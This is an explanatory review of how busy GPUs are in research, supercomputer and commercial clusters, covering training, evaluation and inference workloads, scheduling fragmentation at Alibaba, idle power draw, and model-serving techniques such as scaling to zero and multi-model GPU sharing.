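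The GPUs were busy mainly because of the kind of work they ran. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, made up 3.2 percent of the jobs on Kalos but took 94 percent of the GPU time. Pretraining jobs repeat the same heavy calculations, and the lab had written its own software to run them efficiently. The lab also served its finished models on a separate cluster, so no GPUs on Seren or Kalos were idle between users' requests.

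The smaller jobs used their GPUs less well. Evaluations, which test a model during or after training, made up about 93 percent of the jobs on Kalos but took only 0.8 percent of the GPU time. One evaluation job, which tested how well a model could write computer programs, spent 29.5 percent of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19 percent running the finished programs to test them. The GPU was generating answers for only about half of the job. An average over all jobs on Kalos would mostly describe evaluations. Weighting the jobs by GPU time would make the average mostly describe pretraining.

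The paper concludes that sharing GPUs between jobs may not suit language-model development, because the chips have little time or memory to spare. But the 97 and 99 percent figures come from the GPUs' own reporting, which the paper warns can be a weak measure, so the chips may have had more to spare.

### A university cluster, 2024

In fall 2024, Sheinberg and colleagues studied 319 A100s at a university, where 150 people from 12 departments ran 7,399 jobs in ten days. They measured SM activity instead of the device-reported utilization used in the earlier studies.

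Average compute utilization across the cluster was 29 percent, and average memory use was 16 percent. Half of the jobs had an average SM activity below 5 percent. Only one in ten single-GPU jobs averaged more than 50 percent, compared with one in three jobs that ran for more than eight hours. The cluster average weights jobs by the GPU time they took, so long, busy jobs raise it well above the typical job's utilization.

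Meanwhile, the median job that needed one GPU waited almost two hours in the queue, and the median job that needed several waited about two days. Because each job reserves whole GPUs, a queue means that jobs hold most of the suitable ones, but those GPUs may still be lightly used.

Many of these jobs could probably have shared a GPU. About three-quarters of the single-GPU jobs had average SM activity below 20 percent and never used more than 20 percent of the memory. By those numbers alone, four of them would fit on one GPU. In practice, the jobs would sometimes need the same resources at the same time, and Sheinberg and colleagues did not test how much they would slow each other down.

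The study has several limits. The researchers ran their monitoring tool for months, but they could match jobs to individual GPUs only for the last ten days. Only seven jobs used more than one server. The 29 percent is an average for the entire cluster, so any GPUs not assigned to a job would have lowered it. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering took about 61 percent of the GPU time, while computer science took 5 percent. The results therefore apply more to a mixed research university than to a company that trains AI models.

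### Two supercomputers, 2023 to 2025

Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has 1,792 GPU servers with four A100s each. Jobs normally get whole servers, so someone who needs one GPU receives four. Even if the program keeps that one GPU busy all the time, the job's average utilization across the four is only 25 percent.

Three studies of Perlmutter give quite different impressions of how busy its GPUs are. The first, *Understanding GPU Utilization Using LDMS Data on Perlmutter* (Cankur, Austin and Bhatele), briefly summarizes data from August to December 2023. It reports that most four-GPU jobs actively used only one GPU. It also gives two different figures, 43 and 53.8 percent, for the share of jobs that averaged 30 percent utilization or less.

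*Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports an average GPU utilization of 71.77 percent for 118,276 jobs in July 2024, but this is the average of each job's highest reading. A job that ran at full load for ten seconds and then did nothing for an hour would count as 100 percent. The paper suggests that most jobs use the GPUs efficiently, because 63 percent of them reached at least 75 percent utilization at some point, but a peak doesn't show how busy the GPUs were the rest of the time. The peaks are better evidence of idleness, since a job with a peak of zero almost certainly never used its GPUs. About 14 percent of the jobs peaked at zero, and they took 3 percent of the GPU servers' time.

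Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) provide the most recent data in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, which covers 75,703 jobs from March 2025. They averaged device-reported utilization over each job's full running time and all of its GPUs. The median was 38 percent for jobs on a single server and 45 percent for jobs with five to eight GPUs. Average utilization was highest, at about 47 to 48 percent, for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs. Above that size, medians fell to around 20 percent, probably because the GPUs spent more time communicating and waiting for each other. Jeon and colleagues had seen a drop at 16 GPUs, on the much slower networks of 2017.

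Even these figures are somewhat too high for Perlmutter as a whole, because Cankur and colleagues left out every job that averaged less than 1 percent or ran for less than three minutes. They also found that 12 percent of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs, which is a large share but far from the "most" in the earlier summary. Many of those users may have needed only one GPU but received four because the scheduler assigned whole servers. That can't be the only explanation for idle GPUs, because on SuperCloud, where jobs could share servers, about 40 percent of multi-GPU jobs still left half or more of their GPUs idle.

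Perlmutter's users also do different work from an AI company's. The largest group of jobs, 44 percent, used only the GPUs' 64-bit arithmetic circuits, which scientific simulations often need and AI training rarely needs. In about 80 percent of jobs, memory speed limited the work more than arithmetic speed did, so even a well-written program may leave many of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

Power draw also suggests low GPU use on Polaris, a smaller supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) analyzed all of 2024 in *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*. The four A100s in a server typically drew a combined 400 watts or so, a quarter of their 1,600-watt maximum. They would have drawn about 200 watts when idle. The jobs in this study held at least ten servers, or 40 GPUs, so low use isn't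 limited to beginners trying out a single GPU.

### What the studies have in common, and what cannot be compared

Most of these clusters have a headline figure, but hardly any two of the figures measure the same thing.

| Cluster and period | What the figure is | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Philly, late 2017 | Mean device-reported utilization of GPUs that jobs held | 52% |
| PAI, 2020 | Median device-reported utilization, including serving | 4% |
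| SuperCloud, paper from 2022 | Device-reported utilization of the median job | 16% |
| Seren and Kalos, 2023 | Median device-reported utilization | 97% and 99% |
| Perlmutter, July 2024 | Mean of each job's highest device-reported reading | 72% |
| University cluster, fall 2024 | Mean SM activity across the cluster | 29% |
| Polaris, 2024 | Typical power draw as a share of the maximum | 25% |
| Perlmutter, March 2025 | Device-reported utilization of the median single-server job, without nearly idle jobs | 38% |

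This table can't show whether GPU use has improved since 2017, because its figures aren't directly comparable. Philly's 52 percent is a mean for machine-learning jobs, while Perlmutter's 38 percent is a median for jobs that are largely scientific simulations. The university cluster's 29 percent may represent better use than Philly's 52 percent, because SM activity is a stricter measure. The average also depends on which jobs are left out. If 14 percent of a cluster's jobs never use their GPUs and the rest average 40 percent, the average for all jobs is about 34 percent.

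Clusters that differ widely still share several patterns. A small number of large or long jobs take most of the GPU time, while the typical job is small and often uses its GPUs lightly. Utilization depends more on the kind of work than on who owns the hardware. Pretraining keeps GPUs running almost constantly, whereas interactive sessions leave them idle most of the time. GPUs also lose time for similar reasons, waiting for data, storage, other GPUs or a person.

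The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of current data from AI companies. The newest readings here come from a government supercomputer in March 2025. The only records from clusters built for large language models are from 2023, before AI agents became a major use of GPUs. The Shanghai clusters are probably the closest comparison for a company that mostly pretrains models. Utilization is more likely to resemble that of Philly or the university cluster where hundreds of researchers run small experiments.

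## Why do GPUs stand free while people wait for them?

A cluster can have thousands of free GPUs while jobs wait in its queue. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba cluster with 10,365 GPUs. Tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, although jobs held only 63 to 74 percent of the cluster's A100, A800 and H800 GPUs. The median wait for a single GPU was under two hours.

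The best evidence on the causes comes from Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), the shared cluster that Li and colleagues describe in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*. Their trace covers 14 million jobs from 81 internal departments over six months of 2025, including interactive development, training, and online and offline inference. Zhang and Liao (2026) reanalyzed the public version in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* and found that the cluster grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs over those six months. The trace excludes the pretraining of the largest models, which would probably be the hardest jobs to place.

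Earlier public traces did not combine job priorities, GPU types and network locations. An analyst needs all three to work out why a particular GPU is free.

The median job on ASI waits one second, and 90 percent of high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds. Quotas may hide some demand by keeping larger requests out of the queue. But small requests are also easy to satisfy, and Zhang and Liao found that 78 percent of execution records are for jobs requesting exactly one GPU. Long waits probably affect mainly jobs that need many GPUs at once, as in Duan and colleagues' cluster.

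### Four kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation means that enough GPUs are free in total, but a waiting job cannot use them together. Li and colleagues distinguish four causes.

ASI lets a job with a small model request a fraction of a GPU. If the job takes a quarter, the other three-quarters are free, but a job that needs a whole GPU cannot use them. This now makes almost no difference at ASI because few jobs request fractions.

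GPUs can stand free while people wait because they are spread across partly filled nodes. Suppose four nodes have eight GPUs each, and jobs hold six GPUs on every node. Eight GPUs are free, two per node. Four two-GPU jobs could start immediately, but a job that needs eight GPUs in one node would have to wait. Li and colleagues call such GPUs stranded.

Whether the scheduler could do better depends on the jobs. If every node runs six one-GPU jobs, the operator can move the six jobs from one node into the six free places on the other three, which empties a whole node. If every node runs a single six-GPU job, no rearrangement helps. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *COMPASS-ABS*, turn this difference into a measure of the fragmentation that the scheduler itself causes:

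Avoidable fragmentation = (partly filled nodes now − fewest possible with the same jobs) ÷ all nodes

The example scores (4 − 0) ÷ 4, or 100 percent, with one-GPU jobs and (4 − 4) ÷ 4, or zero, with six-GPU jobs. *Kant* (2025), which describes another cluster scheduler, uses a simpler measure, the share of nodes that are neither empty nor full. That share is 100 percent in both cases. The paper calls this measure coarse because a node with four free GPUs may be more useful than a node with one or three when most jobs request four or eight.

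**Too few CPUs.** An ASI server with eight H20 GPUs may have 192 CPU cores. Six one-GPU jobs that request 32 cores each would take all 192, leaving two GPUs with no cores to supply them with data. Jobs often leave their reserved cores idle, and the median CPU utilization of ASI's nodes is 31 percent. Alibaba uses some of these idle cores by running CPU-only jobs on GPU nodes. However, where those jobs use more cores than the GPU jobs, the median SM utilization of training jobs is 10 percent lower.

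Li and colleagues calculated what share of ASI's idle GPUs would be unusable for requests of various sizes.

| Request | Idle GPUs that could not serve it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU and 8 CPUs | 5% | Too few CPUs |
| 4 GPUs and 32 CPUs | 11% | Partly filled nodes |
| 4 GPUs and 64 CPUs | 16% | Partly filled nodes |
| 8 GPUs and 64 CPUs | 17% | Partly filled nodes |
| 8 GPUs and 128 CPUs | 28% | Too few CPUs |

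These are shares of the idle GPUs, not of the whole cluster. The 28 percent is about 9,000 GPUs, so roughly 32,000 were idle, and more than 20,000 of those could have served even the largest request in the table. Partly filled nodes and missing CPUs are real obstacles, but they don't explain most of ASI's idle GPUs.

**Network location.** Very large models need several nodes, whose GPUs constantly exchange data. In Alibaba's test, a common type of exchange ran at 27 percent higher bandwidth when all the GPUs were under one switch, so users often request this placement. Li and colleagues counted how many large jobs the free GPUs could have served with and without this requirement. XPU-A is their cover name for a GPU from a maker other than NVIDIA.

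| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any location | 128-GPU jobs, one switch | 256-GPU jobs, any location | 256-GPU jobs, one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Any type | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

At least 1,024 A100s were free, enough for eight jobs of 128, but no single switch had 128 of them available. Users can drop the single-switch requirement and accept slower communication. A 27 percent difference in bandwidth changes the speed of the whole job by less than 27 percent, because GPUs spend only part of their time communicating. Scattered GPUs may be the better choice for a job that would otherwise wait for days.

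### Free GPUs of the wrong type

More than 99 percent of ASI's jobs specify a GPU model, compared with 6 percent in an earlier study of Alibaba's PAI cluster. A job that specifies an H20 will wait for one even if thousands of other GPUs are free.

Demand varies widely between GPU types. High-priority jobs held 87 percent of the A10s but only 43 percent of the XPU-As, which made up a fifth of the cluster. These shares imply that XPU-As were roughly a third of the GPUs that high-priority jobs left free. The XPU-A has better specifications than the H20, but at first it reached only 80 percent of the H20's performance on generative models because standard software did not suit its design. Alibaba's engineers rewrote parts of that software, which raised high-priority jobs' requests for XPU-As to 2.5 times their earlier level without any change to the scheduler.

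Machine size also matters. Zhang and Liao found that only 31 percent of ASI's machines can take an eight-GPU job, although those machines contain 74 percent of the GPUs. The other 26 percent of the GPUs are in machines too small for such a job even when empty.

### Moving jobs together

Alibaba regularly moves running jobs onto fewer nodes to free whole nodes. Its program divides the cluster at random into groups of about 500 nodes. Within each group, it starts with nodes that run few jobs, because these are the easiest to empty. If no other node has room for a job, the program looks for a chain of moves. For example, a two-GPU job can't move directly if each of the other nodes has only one free GPU. Moving a one-GPU job from one of those nodes to another frees a second GPU on the first, and the two-GPU job can then move there. The system starts a job's new copy before it stops the old one,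 so that services stay available.

This method finds good moves but not necessarily the best ones. A standard solver took about five minutes to find the best plan for 25 nodes and two days for 100, whereas Alibaba's program takes under two minutes for the cluster. When Li and colleagues replayed two months of the trace, the program reduced the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2 percent. They do not estimate how much this would shorten waits or how many more jobs could run. One obstacle is that users have marked 40 percent of tasks as too important to move.

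Zhou and Wu's simulations suggest that a stricter method could greatly reduce the time a queue is blocked. The researchers replayed part of an earlier Alibaba trace at 95 percent load and examined 90 minutes in detail. With each of six existing schedulers, the queue stayed blocked for all 90 minutes, though the cluster almost always had more free GPUs than the first job in line needed. Over 90 percent of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty nodes, but only 20 to 30 were available. Zhou and Wu's scheduler, which keeps moving small jobs to fill gaps, never left more than two nodes partly filled unnecessarily, and its queue was blocked for about ten minutes in total.

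The simulation assumes that the scheduler can move jobs freely and that each move takes at most ten seconds. The gain would probably be smaller with 40 percent of tasks locked, as at ASI.

For jobs that span several nodes, ASI's scheduler tries to use as few switches as possible. It compares placements by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of the job's GPUs under the first switch, and so on. A job under one switch scores 0, an even split between two switches scores 0.69, and an even split among four scores 1.39. The scheduler gives priority to the placement with the lowest score and places the largest jobs first. Li and colleagues report no overall benefit for this policy and say finding the best arrangement for many jobs at once remains an open problem.

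### Headroom

Headroom is idle capacity that the scheduler counts as allocated because a team's jobs hold it. It occurs mostly in online services, whose traffic rises and falls during the day.

One organization in Duan and colleagues' data requested between 67 and 90 GPUs, depending on the time. If it always held 90, 23 would be idle when demand was lowest. Giving them back every night would save money, but the organization might not get them again in the morning. Alibaba does not preempt high-priority jobs, and the longest 1 percent of tasks in the same cluster ran for at least 19.8 days, about 21 times as long as in 2020. If another team's training job took the 23 GPUs overnight, the organization could be short of capacity for weeks. A service that fails during a big sale could lose far more money than the predictable cost of keeping the GPUs.

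Keeping GPUs in reserve can be sensible for each organization but waste capacity across the cluster. Four organizations that shared A100s all had their highest demand between 10 a.m. and midnight, so they had little to lend each other during the day, and their spare GPUs became available at about the same time. Jobs that can run at night and tolerate interruptions, such as offline inference, are well suited to this capacity.

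ASI's teams offer to lend headroom by marking tasks "Standby", and the amount they offer follows the same pattern. It rises to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. If the published chart counts each hour separately, that is 10,000 GPUs at once, or at least 6 percent of the cluster. Total headroom must be larger, since this figure covers only what teams chose to offer.

### Lending GPUs to jobs that can stop

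The SpotGPU system lends idle GPUs to ASI's cheaper low-priority jobs. Almost all offline inference on ASI runs at low priority, while online inference, training and development run almost entirely at high priority. Developers pay for high priority because a sudden stop could destroy unsaved work, and their interactive sessions are also the longest tasks in the cluster.

When a team marks a task Standby, SpotGPU directs user requests away from it and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing. This releases the GPUs but keeps the task's software environment in place so that the task can restart quickly. When the team wants the GPUs back, SpotGPU sends a stop signal to the low-priority job using them and gives it up to 60 seconds to save its work. Evictions take 13 seconds on average, 95 percent finish within 48 seconds, and SpotGPU has to force fewer than 5 percent. The returning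 service must then restart its program, so the total delay averages more than 13 seconds.

A new high-priority job can also displace low-priority jobs if it finds no suitable free GPUs. To decide which jobs to stop, the scheduler estimates how much work each would lose:

Cost of stopping a job = its number of GPUs × time since it last saved its progress

Suppose a new job needs eight GPUs. One node runs two four-GPU jobs, which last saved their progress 10 and 20 minutes ago. Stopping them would waste 4 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 120 GPU-minutes. Another node runs an eight-GPU job that saved its progress five minutes ago, so stopping it would waste only 8 × 5 = 40 GPU-minutes. The scheduler picks the second node. Compared with a simpler scheduler that stopped randomly chosen jobs, ASI's full method shortened low-priority tasks by 24 percent without slowing high-priority ones.

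High-priority jobs held an average of 68 percent of ASI's GPUs, and high- and low-priority jobs together held 93 percent. Li and colleagues say that SpotGPU raised the share of GPUs held from 68 to 93 percent, but both figures come from the same period, so they do not show what the share would have been without lending, when some users might have paid the full price for GPUs instead. The 25-point difference is at least 28,000 GPUs. Standby therefore accounts for less than half of it, and most low-priority jobs must have run on GPUs that no high-priority job was holding.

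Duan and colleagues compare results before and after the introduction of GFS, an earlier Alibaba scheduler for the same purpose. Between January and October 2024, the allocation ratio rose by 14 percent for A100s and 23 percent for A800s, though demand may also have changed. The paper's October figures contradict each other. In one part, evictions interrupted about half of low-priority runs on average, and up to 94 percent in the late morning, but in another the rate was under 10 percent for every GPU type. The half-empty A800s and the 4.8-hour waits come from the first set of figures, which probably describes the cluster before it used GFS.

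GPUs can be allocated without being busy. Duan and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheduler aims to raise allocation, not utilization. Online inference jobs, the largest type of work at ASI, had a median SM utilization of only 6 percent.

Zhang and Liao's reanalysis also raises doubts about the 93 percent. They added up the GPU-hours in the trace's table of job executions and got 43 percent of the hours the cluster could supply. They do not reconcile this with Alibaba's ratio, and the table may omit some of the time that Alibaba counts. They also found that 53 percent of execution records never reached the state in which a program is ready to work, even though the jobs had been placed on machines with enough GPUs. This shows that many jobs received GPUs but never used them. It doesn't show how much GPU time was lost, because a record that lasted seconds counts as much as one that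 lasted weeks.

### Why jobs rarely share a GPU

GPU sharing used to be routine at Alibaba. On PAI in 2020, 81 percent of tasks requested less than a whole GPU. On ASI the share is 15 percent, and those tasks account for only 2 percent of requested GPUs. They mostly run small image-recognition and recommendation models.

The main change is that generative models now make up 71 percent of ASI's training jobs and 98 percent of its offline inference. The generative models that serve users online fill 94 percent of their GPUs' memory, which leaves almost no room for a second program.

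Small models leave plenty of GPU memory free for other programs, but sharing a GPU is risky for services that must answer quickly, because the programs can slow each other down. Splitting the GPU into fixed hardware slices prevents much of this interference, but a slice large enough for the evening peak is mostly unused at night.

The decline of GPU sharing has made waste harder to see. The scheduler lists three-quarters of a GPU as available when a job requests only a quarter, but it records the whole chip as allocated if the same job holds all of it.

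Sharing can still work on a large scale if one operator controls everything that runs on the GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* describes Aegaeon, a system that lets a single GPU serve several language models by switching between them as they generate text. In a test lasting several months in Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, it reduced the number of H20 GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213. The marketplace can coordinate the models because it handles all their requests, whereas ASI's scheduler has to place independent programs from 81 departments.

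## How much of the time is the hardware that serves models idle?

GPUs that serve models are usually inactive more of the time than GPUs that train them. In a month of measurements at one university, GPUs with a program loaded were inactive 61 percent of the time in serving jobs and 13 percent in training jobs. Inactive time also varies widely between services. It ranged from 14 to 76 percent when the same researchers replayed five public records of requests to commercial models.

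A training job has all its data in advance and can start each round as soon as the last one ends, but a service has to wait for requests from users, which come in bursts. The model stays in the GPU's memory between requests because reloading it can make a user wait half a minute or more.

Even when requests are plentiful, a GPU that writes text uses little of its arithmetic capacity, because its memory can't deliver data fast enough.

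### Why writing text uses so little of the chip

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide language model inference into two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training, and arithmetic speed is often the limit. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the GPU can't generate them in parallel, and it has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

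*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a figure of about two operations per byte of parameters for decoding, which is right if each parameter takes up one byte. In the common two-byte format, the figure is one operation per byte. An A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes a second, so with a single user it does about 2 trillion operations a second, or 0.6 percent of its peak of 312 trillion. It can read a model with 7.5 billion parameters, which takes up 15 GB in this format, at most 133 times a second. This limits the answer to 133 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models several chip designs, also finds that decoding uses 1 percent or less of the arithmetic capacity when there are few users.

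Operators reduce this waste by batching requests. The GPU reads the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for many users. With 64 users, the A100 in the example would reach about 40 percent of its peak if it had nothing else to read. But it must also read each user's KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. The caches grow with the number of users and the length of their conversations, so memory often remains the bottleneck.

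*SLIM* (2026) ran Mistral-7B, a small language model, with 256 simultaneous requests, a load at which adding more hardly raised the output. Memory reads were close to the hardware's limit, while the arithmetic units stayed far below theirs. In *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), an even smaller model handled 512 requests at once, and compute use was still below 20 percent for most of each step. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with half its cores and found that decode slowed by only 22 percent. However, *LIMINAL* finds that arithmetic can become the limit for DeepSeek-V3, a large model, when batches are large and conversations are short.

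Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate GPUs because the two phases have different hardware needs. At Alibaba, the daily average number of GPUs used this way grew from 1,041 to 3,841 in six months of 2025. Most users still request the same type of GPU for both phases, because mixing types is harder to set up and slows communication.

A GPU held back by memory can still show high utilization, because nvidia-smi and SM activity both count time that programs spend waiting for data. Finer measures can also overstate useful work. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* reports a reading of about 72 percent for the matrix multiplications of a 14-billion-parameter model answering 32 requests at once. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and 32 requests fill only half of each block, so much of the apparent work was on empty rows. A very low reading,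 however, usually means that the GPU had no requests to work on.

### Online services at Alibaba

Median SM utilization for online inference on Alibaba's ASI cluster was 6 percent. Li and colleagues found that it was almost equally low for generative models and older ones, but that their memory use was very different.

| Online inference jobs on ASI | GPU memory in use | SM utilization |
|---|---|---|
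| All | 30% | 6% |
| Generative models | 94% | 5% |
| Older models | 20% | 6% |

The older models mostly recommend products, predict which advertisements people will click on, or recognize images. They account for about 70 percent of the GPU-hours in online inference, so ASI's figures are more representative of an online shop than of a chatbot company.

Li and colleagues attribute the 5 percent figure to the memory bottleneck in generative models, but this is probably only part of the reason. If Alibaba's measure works like NVIDIA's SM activity, a GPU generating text continuously should show a much higher reading, even if its threads spent most of their time waiting for memory. Many of these GPUs probably had no requests for long periods, which would fit with the spare capacity that teams hold for peaks and the daily rise and fall in utilization in the trace. The paper doesn't include request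 counts, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes.

The same paper separately compares the three most popular models in online inference. Jobs that ran Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, had a median SM utilization of 26 percent. This was 2.7 times the figure for models that predict clicks and 9.6 times the figure for BERT, an older language model, so those two had medians of roughly 10 and 3 percent. Li and colleagues don't explain why Qwen is so far above the 5 percent for generative models in general, but popular models may get steadier traffic. The 26 percent covers only Qwen, so it shouldn't replace the 5 percent or be averaged with it.

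Li and colleagues suggest pairing an older model with a generative one on the same GPU, so that the older model could use the computing units that the generative model leaves free. Based on the figures in the table, a typical pair would need 114 percent of the GPU's memory, so the generative model would have to use less. This may be possible because serving software commonly reserves memory for KV caches that it may never need.

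### The gaps between requests

Lei and colleagues measured waiting more directly in their execution-idle study. From February 4 to March 7, 2026, they recorded every second the activity and power of 756 GPUs in a university cluster. They counted a GPU as execution-idle if it had a program loaded but showed almost no activity for at least five seconds. For jobs that ran for at least two hours, the time and energy divided as follows.

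| State of the GPU | Share of job time | Share of job energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle (no program loaded) | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

GPUs were therefore doing almost nothing for 39 percent of the time that long jobs held them. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 19.7 percent, because it covers only execution-idle and leaves deep idle out of the total: 15 ÷ (15 + 61) = 15 ÷ 76 = 19.7 percent. (A table in the paper has 19.17 percent, a difference too small to matter.)

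The median pause lasted 9 seconds, one in ten lasted longer than 44 seconds, and one in a hundred lasted longer than about 14 minutes. Counting pauses of one second or more would raise the 19.17 percent figure to 23.8 percent, and counting only those of ten seconds or more would lower it to 15.6 percent.

Lei and colleagues then compared types of work. They sorted the university's jobs by keywords in the job records, so the categories are rough. To see whether commercial demand leaves similar gaps, they also took public records of request arrival times and prompt and answer lengths for services from OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Qwen. They sent matching requests to a 13-billion-parameter model on L40S GPUs for 30 minutes. All the shares below exclude deep idle.

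| Work | Time execution-idle | Energy used while execution-idle |
|---|---|---|
| University: online serving | 61% | 48% |
| University: training | 13% | 6% |
| University: batch inference | 12% | 7% |
| Replay: Azure, coding | 76% | 65% |
| Replay: OpenAI, chat | 72% | 52% |
| Replay: Azure, chat | 29% | 17% |
| Replay: Qwen, reasoning | 18% | 8% |
| Replay: Qwen, chat | 14% | 7% |

In the replays, the median time between two requests to the same GPU was about 4 to 8 seconds. Answer length explains some of the differences in idle time. Coding requests were short, so the GPU was soon idle again, while reasoning models produce long answers that keep it busy.

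The replays show that real traffic is uneven enough to leave large gaps in GPU use when the number of GPUs stays the same. They do not show how idle the GPUs of OpenAI, Microsoft or Alibaba were, because Lei and colleagues scaled the traffic down to a small number of GPUs and kept that number fixed as demand changed. An operator who sent the same requests to half as many GPUs would see much less idle time. Lei and colleagues also counted gaps under five seconds, so the replay figures are somewhat inflated compared with the university's.

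### What a loaded GPU costs while it waits

Lei and colleagues' L40S GPU drew about 110 watts when it had a model in memory but was inactive, roughly three times as much as when it had no model in memory. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found the same pattern in an experiment on three types of GPU.

| GPU | Nothing loaded | Program loaded, inactive |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | 36 W | 102 W |
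| A100 | 54 W | 80 W |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W |

Model size made almost no difference to power draw. Filling 64 GB of an H100's memory changed it by less than one watt. Power draw rises because the clock jumps to full speed as soon as a program opens a connection to the GPU, and stays there.

An operator can save power by manually lowering a GPU's clock speeds when it is idle, but users will notice the delay. When Lei and colleagues replayed the Azure coding requests, they lowered the computing and memory clocks after three seconds without activity. Average power fell by 34 percent, but the time within which 95 percent of requests finished rose from 2.3 to 6.0 seconds. Lowering only the computing clock cut average power by 22 percent and raised that time to 3.0 seconds.

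Lei and colleagues estimate that the electricity used during execution-idle time on their cluster cost $944 in one month, a small fraction of the price of one new high-end GPU. For most operators, the bigger loss is that nobody else can use the GPU while it sits idle.

### Large and small services

A service with a huge number of users can keep its machines much busier, because bursts of requests from different users partly cancel out. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Idle machines accounted for about 0.02 watt-hours of that, or roughly 10 percent. Google keeps these machines ready for sudden peaks and for failures elsewhere.

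Machines must have been idle more than 10 percent of the time, because an idle machine draws less power than a busy one. If an idle machine drew a third as much, for example, machines would have been idle about 23 percent of the time, which is still far below most of the figures for serving at the university.

At the other extreme, Vadari monitored 14 H100s in production for 18 days and found an average utilization of 0.11 percent. Half of them had a program loaded. The sample is too small to treat as typical, but it shows that a company can keep expensive GPUs ready for almost no traffic.

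### Scaling to zero

If a model gets few requests, the operator can unload it, release the GPU, and load the model again when the next request arrives. This is called scaling to zero. Whoever sends that request has to wait while the model loads, a delay known as a cold start.

Vadari measured cold starts of 30 seconds on an H100 and about 11 seconds on an A100 and an L40S for the same 7-billion-parameter model. Reading the parameters is often the smaller part of the delay. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that starting a 13-billion-parameter model with ordinary software took up to 26.9 seconds, of which copying the parameters to the GPU took only about 4.6. Most of the rest went into starting the serving program, testing how much memory it could use and reserving that memory.

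Vadari also calculates how long a model must go without requests before unloading it saves electricity:

Break-even time = power while loading × loading time ÷ extra power of a loaded, inactive GPU

For the 7-billion-parameter model on the H100, this is 124 W × 30 s ÷ 49.9 W, or about 75 seconds. For a model ten times the size, Vadari assumes longer loading times and higher power, which gives about four and a half minutes.

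These break-even times are probably too long. The calculation uses a draw of 124 watts for the whole loading period, but Vadari measured only about 71 watts for the first 22 seconds, no more than an empty H100 draws. Counting only the electricity used above that level would shorten the break-even time considerably, although the calculation also leaves out the rest of the server.

In a simulated day of bursty traffic, Vadari's rule of unloading the model after four and a half minutes used 23 percent less energy than keeping it loaded. The rule caused 48 cold starts and added an average of 4.5 seconds per request. The model would already be loaded for most requests, but a few would wait 45 seconds.

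In a shared cluster, unloading a model can save far more than electricity, but only if another job uses the GPU. If one does, there may be no free GPU when the service's users return.

Many operators compromise by keeping a program loaded for a limited time after its last request. *Firepool* (2026) describes such a system at LinkedIn, where starting a new worker takes 22 seconds in production. In tests on a small cluster, keeping workers for 60 seconds used 24 to 52 percent as much capacity as an always-on pool and typically added less than 50 milliseconds of delay. Keeping them for 15 minutes used 15 percent more capacity than the always-on pool, because the system started extra workers in every burst and then kept them. On H200 GPUs, reusing loaded workers used 15 percent more GPU time per job than starting new ones, but the work ran 3.6 times as fast.

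### Many models on one GPU

Cloud companies that offer hundreds of models have especially many GPUs waiting for requests, because even an unpopular model needs at least one GPU. Xiang and colleagues counted 779 models in Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. The least popular 94.1 percent received 1.35 percent of the requests but held 17.7 percent of roughly 30,000 GPUs. These more than 5,000 GPUs each received less than one request every five seconds, whereas a GPU serving a single busy model can typically handle several per second.

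Scaling to zero helps less here than one might expect, because language models take so long to answer. In Xiang and colleagues' data, a rarely used model received a request every 27 seconds on average and needed almost 17 seconds to answer it. The expected number of models with at least one request in progress is

Active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

where M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests per second for each, and T is the time per answer in seconds. With 100 models, λ = 0.037 and T = 16.79, about 46 are active at any moment. If each active model needs its own GPU, the operator needs 46 GPUs for 3.7 requests a second, which one or two GPUs could handle if all the requests were for the same model.

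Aegaeon gets around this by switching models in the middle of an answer, which works because a GPU generates text faster than people read it. Suppose a GPU serves three models and generates a token every 0.025 seconds, while users need one only every 0.1 seconds. The GPU works on the first model for three seconds and generates 120 tokens for each of that model's users, enough for 12 seconds of reading. It then spends three seconds on each of the other two models. Switching takes another three seconds in total, so the GPU returns to the first model after 12 seconds, when its users reach the end of their text.

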